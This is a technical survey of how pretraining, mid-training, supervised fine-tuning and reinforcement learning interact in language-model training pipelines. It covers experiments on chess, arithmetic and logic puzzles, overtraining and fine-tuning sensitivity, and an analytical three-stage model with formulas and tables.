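To test the pattern on language, the team pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They took 14 versions from different points in that run and put each through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the slope again grew with the number of tokens. Because only the amount of pretraining varied, this check cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the token count, and it does not test the effect of model size.

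In chess, pretraining loss is probably an unusually good guide to performance after reinforcement learning. The models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, each puzzle has a single accepted solution, and all the pretraining data concern the skill that reinforcement learning later rewards. A general language model's loss is an average over news, fiction, code and much else, so models with similar losses may differ in mathematical ability. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models.

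An error in the fine-tuning code may also have somewhat inflated the apparent benefit of larger models. The code omitted an adjustment that helps models handle longer inputs, and restoring it helped the smaller models most.

### The largest gains come from partial competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled both the content and the amount of pretraining. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of operations and trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

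In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. The model could then solve nearly all of these within 128 attempts, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on the problems that pretraining had covered, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems longer than those in pretraining, including those with 15 to 20 operations. When the training problems were much easier or harder than these, the reward stagnated.

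Zhang and colleagues then kept reinforcement learning the same and varied the share of relatively hard problems in the pretraining data. With almost no hard problems, the policy learned little during reinforcement learning. With a share of 20%, reinforcement learning added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a share of 50%, it added only a modest amount because the starting model was already much better. The final score still rose with each increase in the share, although excess pretraining can do harm in other pipelines.

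Raising the share of hard problems in pretraining from almost zero to 20% therefore makes reinforcement learning more useful, so weak pretraining is a bottleneck in that range. From 20% to 50%, the interaction becomes negative. The gains from the two stages overlap because pretraining now teaches some of what reinforcement learning would have taught. A small gain from reinforcement learning can thus mean either that the starting model is too weak or that it has little left to learn. The second explanation may apply to the larger policies of Hou and colleagues. The starting model's score before reinforcement learning usually shows which explanation is right.

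The team found a similar threshold when they changed the setting of the problems from animals in a zoo to teachers in schools. In pretraining, the school setting appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. If these made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed in the school setting, even though half of the problems used for reinforcement learning were set there. At 1%, it succeeded on problems with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The content of the examples also mattered, since 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer in another experiment where the examples covered the full range of difficulty.

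### Mid-training as a remedy

If the pretrained model lacks something that reinforcement learning needs, a developer can add it through mid-training without repeating pretraining. *OctoThinker* did this with Llama-3.2-3B, an open model. Before mid-training, Llama gained little from reinforcement learning on mathematics and even got worse on one benchmark, while Qwen2.5-3B, a model of similar size, improved substantially with the same training. Llama tended to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

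The team then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens from various collections of mathematical web pages before repeating reinforcement learning. Two of the collections, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, had fairly similar effects on the base model's scores, but after reinforcement learning the first led to large gains and the second to only marginal ones. Similarly, versions mid-trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the version with 100 billion did better afterwards. A developer who chose mid-training data by the base model's score alone could easily have missed both differences.

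Examples of long reasoning helped further but made reinforcement learning unstable. The team restored stability by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages. With 220 billion tokens of mid-training, the best version of Llama matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning.

Part of the improvement was ordinary mathematical skill. Mid-training had already raised this version's average on four benchmarks from 10.6 to 23.5 before any reinforcement learning. Qwen is also an imperfect comparison, because Wu and colleagues found that a related model had memorised many problems from one of those benchmarks. Comparing Llama with and without mid-training avoids that difficulty, although the team deliberately added questions that resembled the benchmarks.

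Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), as summarised in Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), linked such stalls to missing reasoning habits: checking one's work, going back after a mistake, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits improved less under identical reinforcement learning. After continued pretraining on text rich in them, a model that had plateaued kept improving under the same reinforcement learning, so the starting model was the bottleneck.

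Mid-training also takes compute that a developer could have used for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared the two at equal compute on their arithmetic problems. For problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, using 80% of the compute for mid-training and 20% for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. For the hardest problems, 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement learning was best, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. But with more total compute, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training mostly saved compute because their starting model could already solve some of the training problems, whereas Llama-3.2-3B had made little progress without mid-training.

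### Predicting gains from existing skills

In November 2026, Qu proposed two measurements that developers could make before reinforcement learning to predict whether it will help. Full-solution support is the chance that the model writes a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably the model performs each separate step when the tester supplies the intermediate results. Qu scores primitive coverage by the lowest success rate among the steps, because one unreliable step can ruin a solution.

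If the model knows the steps a task requires and can already combine them into complete solutions, reinforcement learning should mainly make those solutions more reliable. If it knows the steps but never completes a solution, it may need examples of how to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, mid-training or supervised fine-tuning should teach those first.

Qu tested the idea with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Three small models learned each operation separately. Qu then gave them 0, 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations and trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@1 on new combinations before and after reinforcement learning, in percent.

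| Examples of combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models performed the separate operations almost perfectly from the start, but without examples of combinations, none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Two learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while the third, Gemma, improved. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough to start learning. Similar chance successes could explain why Yuan and colleagues saw policies learn to combine skills while *Select and Improve* reports no progress without examples.

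For Qwen3-1.7B, the gain was 39 points after 100 examples but only 24 after 300, when the model already solved most of the problems. Zhang and colleagues found the same rise and fall, which is expected with pass-or-fail rewards.

Primitive coverage was a poorer guide to whether reinforcement learning would help. Some models were trained on the first operation by itself, but on the second only through 300 examples that combined operations. These models failed almost every test of the second operation alone, yet reinforcement learning improved their pass@1 by 17 to 39 points. Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage has not yet been shown to predict anything beyond what full-solution support predicts. It would also be harder to measure on real problems, which can be solved in several ways and divided into steps differently.

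The training just before reinforcement learning may also matter. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@k. When they fine-tuned the models first, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened abilities the models already had. But fine-tuning cannot explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models.

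## Early gains that later stages lose

Better pretraining usually makes reinforcement learning more effective, but an upgrade to an early stage can raise that stage's score and still leave the finished model no better, or even worse. A bottleneck in a later stage can explain why the finished model doesn't improve, but not why it gets worse. When it gets worse, the upgrade has usually damaged something the later stage relies on, such as the variety of the model's answers, or has made the later stage's settings unsuitable. Improving the later stage recovers a gain that a bottleneck was limiting, but fixing damage usually requires a different choice in the early stage.

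### Returns from longer pretraining

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch for *EvoLM*, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters, to follow such effects through a whole pipeline. The full pipeline was pretraining on educational web pages, mid-training on mathematical text, SFT on questions with worked answers, and PPO with a pass-or-fail reward. Pretraining ranged from about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla paper recommends, to 320 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Each pretraining run completed its own learning-rate schedule instead of being taken as a checkpoint from a longer run.

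The smaller model's average on simple language benchmarks rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, then by less than a point more by 160 billion. Qi, Nie and colleagues report that gains level off at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and that much the same happens after SFT and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the most common of 16 answers was correct.

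| Pretraining tokens | Maths, after SFT | Maths, after RL | Other reasoning, after SFT | Other reasoning, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 14.1 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 31.0 |
| 160 billion | 14.2 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| 320 billion | 16.1 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 29.9 |

The main cause is diminishing returns within pretraining rather than a bottleneck in post-training, since the base model levelled off too. On maths, quadrupling the tokens still added 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. The only sign that later stages lost any of the gain is on the other reasoning tasks, where the score after reinforcement learning fell by 1.7 points with the last doubling of tokens, a difference small enough to be noise.

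A larger model also did not help until it had enough data. With 80 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 20.0 on maths after reinforcement learning, slightly below the smaller model. With 160 billion, it scored 34.8 and the smaller model 22.5, so its score relative to the smaller model's rose by almost 14 points. Qi, Nie and colleagues conclude that size helps only once pretraining is saturated, but 160 billion tokens is just 40 per parameter for the larger model, well below their own threshold for saturation.

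### Models that become harder to fine-tune

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a clearer loss at much higher ratios. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B (an older open model with 1 billion parameters) saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on a public set of conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on general benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It did only about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token version, so the second half of pretraining did not improve the fine-tuned model.

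The decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Models with 7 billion parameters did not show it up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so larger models may avoid the decline or may not have reached the threshold. The decline also depended on the task. When the team fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept rising with more pretraining, while some general abilities declined.

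Springer and colleagues attribute the loss to growing sensitivity to parameter changes. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, perplexity rose more in models that had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the perplexity of the noised model falls. Later, sensitivity grows faster than the base model improves, and perplexity rises again. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shaped curve.

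Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the damage:

$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

L is the pretraining loss, Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the parameters θ, and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. After long pretraining the slope of the loss is close to zero, so the curvature determines how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move. If pretraining doubles the curvature, the same fine-tuning does twice as much damage. Halving the size of the change cuts the damage to a quarter, but the model may then learn too little of the new task. In some of the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, damage still grew at the learning rate that was best for the new task.

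They also prove that the effect occurs in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. In the idealised case, learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise of scale γ then adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network. If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1.0 and the noise then adds 0.1, whereas learning a feature of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by 0.0025 and the noise then adds 0.005. Once the remaining features are weaker than 0.1, more pretraining still improves the network before the noise but makes it worse afterwards.

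### Training length or learning rate

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate is the real cause. They examined two open models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

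This evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Training length may also matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models and still found that models trained on more tokens were more sensitive. But longer runs also take more steps at low learning rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests this more directly by keeping the pre-training learning rate high. It compares a constant rate with several falling schedules, using the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. The table shows the constant rate's lead over the best falling schedule, in points.

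| Model | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |

The order reversed in all four cases. The leads after SFT are small, and they are averages over only three benchmarks.

Watts and colleagues reduced the curvature explicitly. Their method finds the small parameter change that would raise the loss most and trains the model to do well despite it. They fine-tuned models with 60 million parameters on code until all had learned the new data equally well. Pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 in models pretrained with this method and by 0.5 in ordinary ones. Before fine-tuning, the method's models had similar or slightly higher pretraining loss. The advantage remained among models with equal pretraining loss, so slower pretraining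 does not fully explain it. Using the method only during a 50-billion-token mid-training phase of OLMo-2-1B reduced forgetting after maths fine-tuning by 31%.

Weight decay, a pretraining setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, can create a similar conflict. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter. A weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the same value was best for both.

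Gains from more pretraining can also last through fine-tuning, so these results don't support less pretraining in general. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that small models trained well beyond the Chinchilla ratio still beat Chinchilla-optimal ones after fine-tuning, although the best amount of extra training was somewhat lower than for base models. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models that were stronger than others of the same size after pretraining were still stronger after fine-tuning, throughout the range tested.

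### Too much mid-training

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, propose mixing all the stages together, but their conventional baselines are also a useful experiment. They pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, then mid-trained it on about 800,000 worked solutions to logic puzzles that assign people to floors. They made one, two or four passes over these solutions at each of two learning rates, then gave all six resulting models the same 6,000 reinforcement learning updates. The test puzzles required combinations of reasoning steps that the solutions never showed. The table gives pass@1 in percent, with the results after reinforcement learning averaged over two runs.

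| Passes | Peak learning rate | Familiar patterns, before RL | New combinations, before RL | New combinations, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 78.8 | 1.19 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 87.0 | 1.86 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 90.7 | 2.02 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 65.2 | 2.09 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 78.8 | 2.05 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 87.7 | 1.85 | 18.8 |

At the higher learning rate, going from two passes to four raised both pass@1 scores before reinforcement learning but lowered the final pass@1 score by nine points. The model that scored highest on new combinations before reinforcement learning, both with one attempt per puzzle and with 16 attempts (16%), scored lowest afterward. With one attempt, all six models initially scored so close to zero on new combinations that one could hardly have used this score to pick the best starting model.

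Four passes gave the best result at the lower learning rate, so the evidence does not support a simple rule of stopping early. Repetition alone does not explain the harm either. Song and colleagues also mixed the same solutions into the last fifth of pretraining and kept adding some during reinforcement learning. The two best settings for these mixed runs used roughly two and four passes before reinforcement learning began, and the best mixed run finished above every conventional one.

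### Fine-tuning scores and results after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues' eight-epoch model beat their two-epoch model before reinforcement learning but not after it, and they found other cases like this. With Qwen3-4B, adding SFT examples substantially raised the score after SFT but did not change it after reinforcement learning. Repeating the examples for more epochs lowered the final score. Training on only the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly but led to significantly worse final models. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to imitate but teach it less about long reasoning.

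The training objective can have the same effect. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles before and after identical reinforcement learning, and the ranking changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B, the objective with the highest score after SFT produced the worst model after reinforcement learning. That objective trained the model only on tokens to which it already gave a fairly high probability.

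Zhang, Xu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the example answers, which another model wrote, and the answers the policy writes during reinforcement learning. The policy may learn a first step from an example but be very unlikely to write the steps that follow, so it later takes the first step and fails to continue correctly. They give each token more weight if the policy is likely to write the rest of the example after it. With this weighting, Qwen3-1.7B solved 38.3% of the puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT.

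Loss of variety is another likely mechanism, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all have the same score. *PriFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method, DFT, that scored higher than ordinary SFT but gained less from reinforcement learning, especially in pass@16, and left the model with a narrower spread of token probabilities. *SignalReasoner* (2026) suggests the same problem may have affected its 3-billion-parameter model for signal-processing mathematics. The model's loss on held-out solutions fell from 1.01 to 0.684 before rising to about 0.71, and starting reinforcement learning from the end of that run gave noticeably worse accuracy than starting from an earlier point.

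A high SFT score does no harm in itself. *PriFT*'s method produced strong SFT scores and the best overall results after reinforcement learning. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the models that were better after fine-tuning generally stayed ahead after reinforcement learning, across three base models.

Smaller gains from reinforcement learning don't always mean that earlier training damaged the model. When Qi, Nie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for up to 32 epochs, maths scores levelled off at about eight epochs, and reinforcement learning then added less. Both stages used the same kinds of questions, so fine-tuning may have already taught some of what reinforcement learning would have. Scores on other reasoning tasks peaked at two to four epochs and then fell, which is a clearer sign of damage.

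### Choosing by the final result

Developers can avoid most of these mistakes by choosing early-stage settings based on the score after the last stage. This is often practical for pretraining settings, because fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Watts and colleagues, for example, ran over 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on the models from about 80 pretraining runs. The later stage needs tuning for each candidate, since a model that looks fragile at one learning rate may do well at a lower one.

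Running full reinforcement learning on every candidate is harder, and short trials can mislead because the policy that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. Kang and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome from the loss on held-out reasoning examples and from pass@k with a large k, which both take less compute. These measures explained a larger share of the variation in outcomes than SFT scores did, with an increase of up to 0.5. Kang and colleagues also suggest discarding any model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that pass@k did not always rank different training objectives correctly, so the remaining candidates still need a full run.

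The best choice also depends on what the last stage is. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several epochs of SFT help when nothing follows it, but stopping earlier can be better before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning method also matters. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares ordinary SFT for software agents with a version that also trains the model to predict how its environment will respond. At 8 billion parameters, the second version trailed ordinary SFT by 1.3 points with one attempt and 2.2 with 16. After GRPO, it still trailed by 1.3 points with one attempt but led by 3.4 with 16. After a different method, ECHO, it led by 1.8 points with one attempt but trailed by 1.1 with 16.

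## A solvable model of a three-stage pipeline

Judging every early-stage setting by the finished model takes many complete training runs. In a simple enough mathematical model, one can calculate the results instead. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model of pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. Its inputs are lists of random numbers rather than language, and its task is a series of yes-or-no decisions.

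### The three stages

Each input is a list of D numbers. Inputs vary strongly along some directions, called the signal, and weakly along the others, called the noise. In most of the calculations, a fifth of the directions are signal, and each noise direction has a tenth of the variance of a signal direction. A fixed rule called the teacher uses only the signal to determine the right decision for each input.

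Pretraining uses N inputs without any decisions attached. A linear autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it, finds the directions along which these inputs vary most. These would be exactly the signal directions if the data were unlimited, but chance fluctuations in a finite sample tilt them slightly, so the compressed input loses some signal and includes some noise. The directions stay fixed after pretraining.

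The two later stages train a student, which sees only the compressed input. It starts with random weights, so at first it is right half of the time. Each episode consists of T decisions, each about a fresh input. In SFT, the student gets a label for every decision and corrects its weights whenever its decision differs from the label, but a share ε of the labels is wrong. In reinforcement learning, it changes its weights only after an episode in which all T decisions were right. This stage comes from the model in *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

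In symbols, the student decides ŷ = sign(w·Πx), where x is the input, Π the compression and w the student's weights. The two kinds of update are

$$\text{SFT:}\;\; w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{T\sqrt{D}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde y_t\,\Pi x_t\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y_t\neq\tilde y_t] \qquad \text{RL:}\;\; w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{T\sqrt{D}}\,R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\,\Pi x_t$$

Here ỹ is the label, η is the learning rate, and R is 1 if the whole episode was right and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is 1 when the decision and the label differ.

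When D is large, four averages are enough to calculate the student's accuracy. They measure the size of the student's weights and their agreement with the teacher's weights, separately for signal and noise directions. The equations for these averages are approximate but match simulations closely.

### The error that pretraining leaves

The student never sees the signal that the compression discards, so no later training can recover it. For large amounts of data, even the best possible student has an error rate of

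$$e_{\min} \approx \frac{\Delta\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\pi(1-\Delta)}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha=\frac{N}{D}$$

where ρ is the share of directions that carry signal and Δ is the relative variance of the noise. The ratio α is the number of pretraining inputs per dimension. With ρ at 0.2 and Δ at 0.1, the limit is 1.6% when α is 4. Four times the data halves it to 0.8%, and another fourfold increase halves it again to 0.4%. The second increase uses four times as much extra data as the first and gains half as much.

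The square root arises because the teacher's decision is the sign of a number that the student can only estimate. After pretraining, the student still cannot account for a share of that number's variance. This share is 0.25% when α is 4 and is inversely proportional to the amount of data. The student gets the sign wrong mainly when the number is smaller in magnitude than the missing part. The typical size of the missing part, and so the chance of an error, grows with the square root of the missing variance.

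Small errors add up over an episode. At an error rate of 1.6% per decision, the best possible student gets all six decisions right in 91% of episodes. Quadrupling the data raises this to 95%.

Actual training does not reach the minimum error. With correct labels and a constant learning rate, SFT ends with about 1.4 times the minimum. The final error of reinforcement learning also falls as the inverse square root of α but stays above the minimum. One reason is that a reward strengthens whatever the student did in a successful episode, which favours the directions with the most variance, even if others are more informative.

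The signal also has to stand out. At the same large α, raising Δ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the error nine times as large, so reaching the same accuracy takes 81 times as much data.

### Why reinforcement learning starts slowly

If each decision is right with probability P, all T decisions in an episode are right with probability P^T. The table gives the share of episodes that earn a reward.

| Chance that one decision is right | Episodes of 6 decisions | Episodes of 12 decisions |
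|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |

An untrained student therefore needs 64 episodes of six decisions, on average, to earn one reward, and 4,096 episodes of twelve. As it improves, rewards become more frequent and learning speeds up. With perfect pretraining, weights of fixed length and a small learning rate, the speed is

$$\frac{dP}{d\tau} \;\propto\; P^{\,T-1}\,\sin\!\big(\pi(1-P)\big)$$

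where τ is training time. The first factor is the chance that the other T − 1 decisions are also right, without which a right decision earns nothing. The second shrinks as the student has less left to learn. Together they produce an S-shaped curve, much like the ones that Khatri and colleagues fitted to language models.

According to this formula, when episodes have six decisions, getting the student from 50% to 70% accuracy takes 73% of the time needed to reach 90%. With twelve decisions, it takes 95%. SFT avoids this delay because it corrects individual decisions from the start. If SFT brings the student to 70%, reinforcement learning can skip the slowest part.

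Patel, Confavreux and colleagues report that longer SFT also lowered the error that reinforcement learning eventually reached, with diminishing returns. They re-optimised the learning rate at every step, so this result may not hold for ordinary settings. In real pipelines, longer SFT can also make the final model worse, for example by reducing the variety of its answers. The solvable model can't capture this loss of variety, because its student always makes the same decision about the same input.

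A more lenient reward also shortens the wait. If an episode of six decisions can contain one mistake and still earn the reward, learning is five times as fast at the start. Late in training, however, most episodes with a mistake earn the reward too, so the error falls extremely slowly. Patel, Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in the video game Bossfight, where players dodge projectiles. Agents that lost after a single hit learned more slowly than agents with four lives, but eventually played better.

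### A check on a language model

To test whether SFT shortens the wait in practice, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues trained OLMo-2 1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K's school word problems. They set aside 747 training problems for SFT and used the rest for reinforcement learning. Some models skipped SFT, while others had 20, 60, 100 or 300 steps of it, with eight examples per step. All models then had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning using GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward. The team repeated each setting three times.

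The reward stayed near zero at first without SFT and rose sooner with it. The untrained model could already write coherent answers in the required format, so SFT probably did more than teach the format. SFT also added little training time, taking less than an hour on one GPU compared with eight hours for reinforcement learning.

The result fits how GRPO learns. With eight answers per problem and a success rate of 1.6%, about 88% of groups contain no right answer, so the policy learns nothing from them. At 26%, only 9% of groups contain no right answer. But the team did not measure how many separate decisions a GSM8K solution requires or how reliable each one is. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that SFT shortens the wait, but it does not test the formula P^T.

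### Wrong labels

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues also calculated how much the final error of SFT rises when some labels are wrong, and found that it rises less with better pretraining. They kept the length of the student's weights fixed and again re-optimised the learning rate at every step.

The conclusion reverses in a simpler version from the paper's appendix, where the learning rate is constant and the weights can grow freely. The final error is then

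$$e = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big[(1-2\varepsilon)(1-m)\big]$$

where m is the share of variance that pretraining leaves out of reach. The table applies this formula with the same values of ρ and Δ as before.

| Pretraining inputs per dimension | Best possible student | SFT, all labels right | SFT, 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 64 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 14.4% |

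Increasing pretraining from 4 to 16 inputs per dimension reduces error by 1.1 points if all the labels are right, but by only 0.1 points if 5% are wrong, so the labels are the bottleneck. The wrong labels add 12.3 points of error before the increase and 13.3 after it.

Wrong labels do so much harm here because they keep pushing the weights in wrong directions, and a constant learning rate never averages out the resulting errors. Lowering the constant does not help, because it shrinks the weights in the same proportion as the errors. Better pretraining can therefore make a pipeline more tolerant of wrong labels, but only with suitable training settings. Similarly, a verifier's random errors may slow learning or cap it, depending on the training objective.

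### Dividing the compute

The model also allows a search for the best division of a compute budget among all three stages. Apart from a constant factor, the budget B has to satisfy

$$5M\alpha + T\,(\tau_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\tau_{\mathrm{RL}}) \le B$$

where M is the number of pretraining steps and each unit of τ stands for D episodes. Pretraining received the largest share at every budget examined. This depends heavily on M, which the team set to 1,000. With six decisions per episode, one more pretraining input per dimension then takes as much compute as 833 units of later training. In separate simulations, the team trained the autoencoder for 10,000 steps to make sure that it had finished learning. Charging for that many would make the same pretraining data ten times as expensive.

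The best way to divide the remaining compute between SFT and reinforcement learning depends on how accurate the labels are. If they are all correct, SFT is the best use of it. As more of them are wrong, the best share for reinforcement learning rises, because rewards in this model are always correct.

With 20% of the labels wrong, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. When the budget is small, a student has little time to wait for rewards, so SFT takes priority. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues link the later shift back towards SFT to the effect of SFT on the final error of reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by contrast, the best share kept rising over the range studied. The rise and fall may therefore be specific to this model and its optimised learning rate.

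The team also compared the full pipeline with versions that skipped a stage, with 30% of the labels wrong. Pretraining followed by SFT outperformed pretraining followed by reinforcement learning when compute was scarce, but did worse when it was plentiful. The full pipeline did best throughout the range they studied.

These calculations assume that an episode of SFT takes the same compute as an episode of reinforcement learning, although for language models reinforcement learning takes more because the model has to write answers. But they also leave out the cost of getting good labels, which could make SFT much less attractive.

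### If reinforcement learning could change the features

Pretraining imposes a limit because the compression stays fixed. In language models, later training can change every layer, so whether a similar limit applies depends on how much that training changes the features, the patterns that a network detects in its input.

Two recent studies suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's features fairly little. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the features of a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it trained on mathematics. About ten changed substantially, mostly in the last layers, and many of these concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. Strengthening such features by hand in the model from before reinforcement learning recovered around 80% of the gain. But after 2,000 further training steps, the share of correct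 answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did not only improve formatting.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two base models on identical data, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the existing ones but kept adjusting some. Fixed features therefore seem a better approximation for reinforcement learning than for SFT. On a common-sense test, SFT also cut the score of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 77.6 to 30.1, while reinforcement learning left it at 76.1. A solvable model with fixed features and a single task cannot represent such losses.

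If reinforcement learning could change the features, the error left by pretraining would no longer be a strict limit. The rewards depend on the teacher's decisions, which use the whole signal, so they carry information about the part of the signal that compression discarded. When the student sees the full input, the paper's equations allow the student's error to fall to zero. Poor pretraining might then only delay the student, and the best share of compute for pretraining would probably be smaller.

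The slow start would remain, because P^T follows from the reward rule and does not depend on how the student represents its input. But P^T does assume that mistakes are independent. In a real solution, one misunderstanding can cause mistakes in several steps. Completely correct solutions are then more common than P^T predicts for the same average accuracy per step, and the slow start is shorter.

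Patel, Confavreux and colleagues relax the assumption of fixed abilities in a second model, where reinforcement learning adjusts eight separate skills and how the student combines them. Training went faster when the skills started out stronger, and skills that the task did not use deteriorated only slightly. But the researchers set each skill's starting level by hand instead of deriving it from pretraining data, so this model does not show how much of the error left by pretraining could be removed later.

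## Whether frontier models show plateaus

Most experiments that isolate one training stage use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. People often apply their findings to the largest models anyway, arguing that because a finished model needs every stage of its pipeline and some stages improve slowly, progress must flatten however much developers improve the rest.

Even if both premises are true, they support only a weaker conclusion. If overall quality equals that of the weakest stage, it rises as fast as that stage improves and stops rising only when that stage stops improving. A milder bottleneck slows progress gradually. Under the CES formula with ρ = −1, if one stage doubles every year while the other improves by 10% a year, output grows by 42% in the first year and 14% in the fifth, and its growth rate then approaches 10%. Progress reaches a lasting plateau only if one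 stage has stopped improving and the others cannot make up for it.

Outsiders could hardly test any of this on frontier models until November and December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of models going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.

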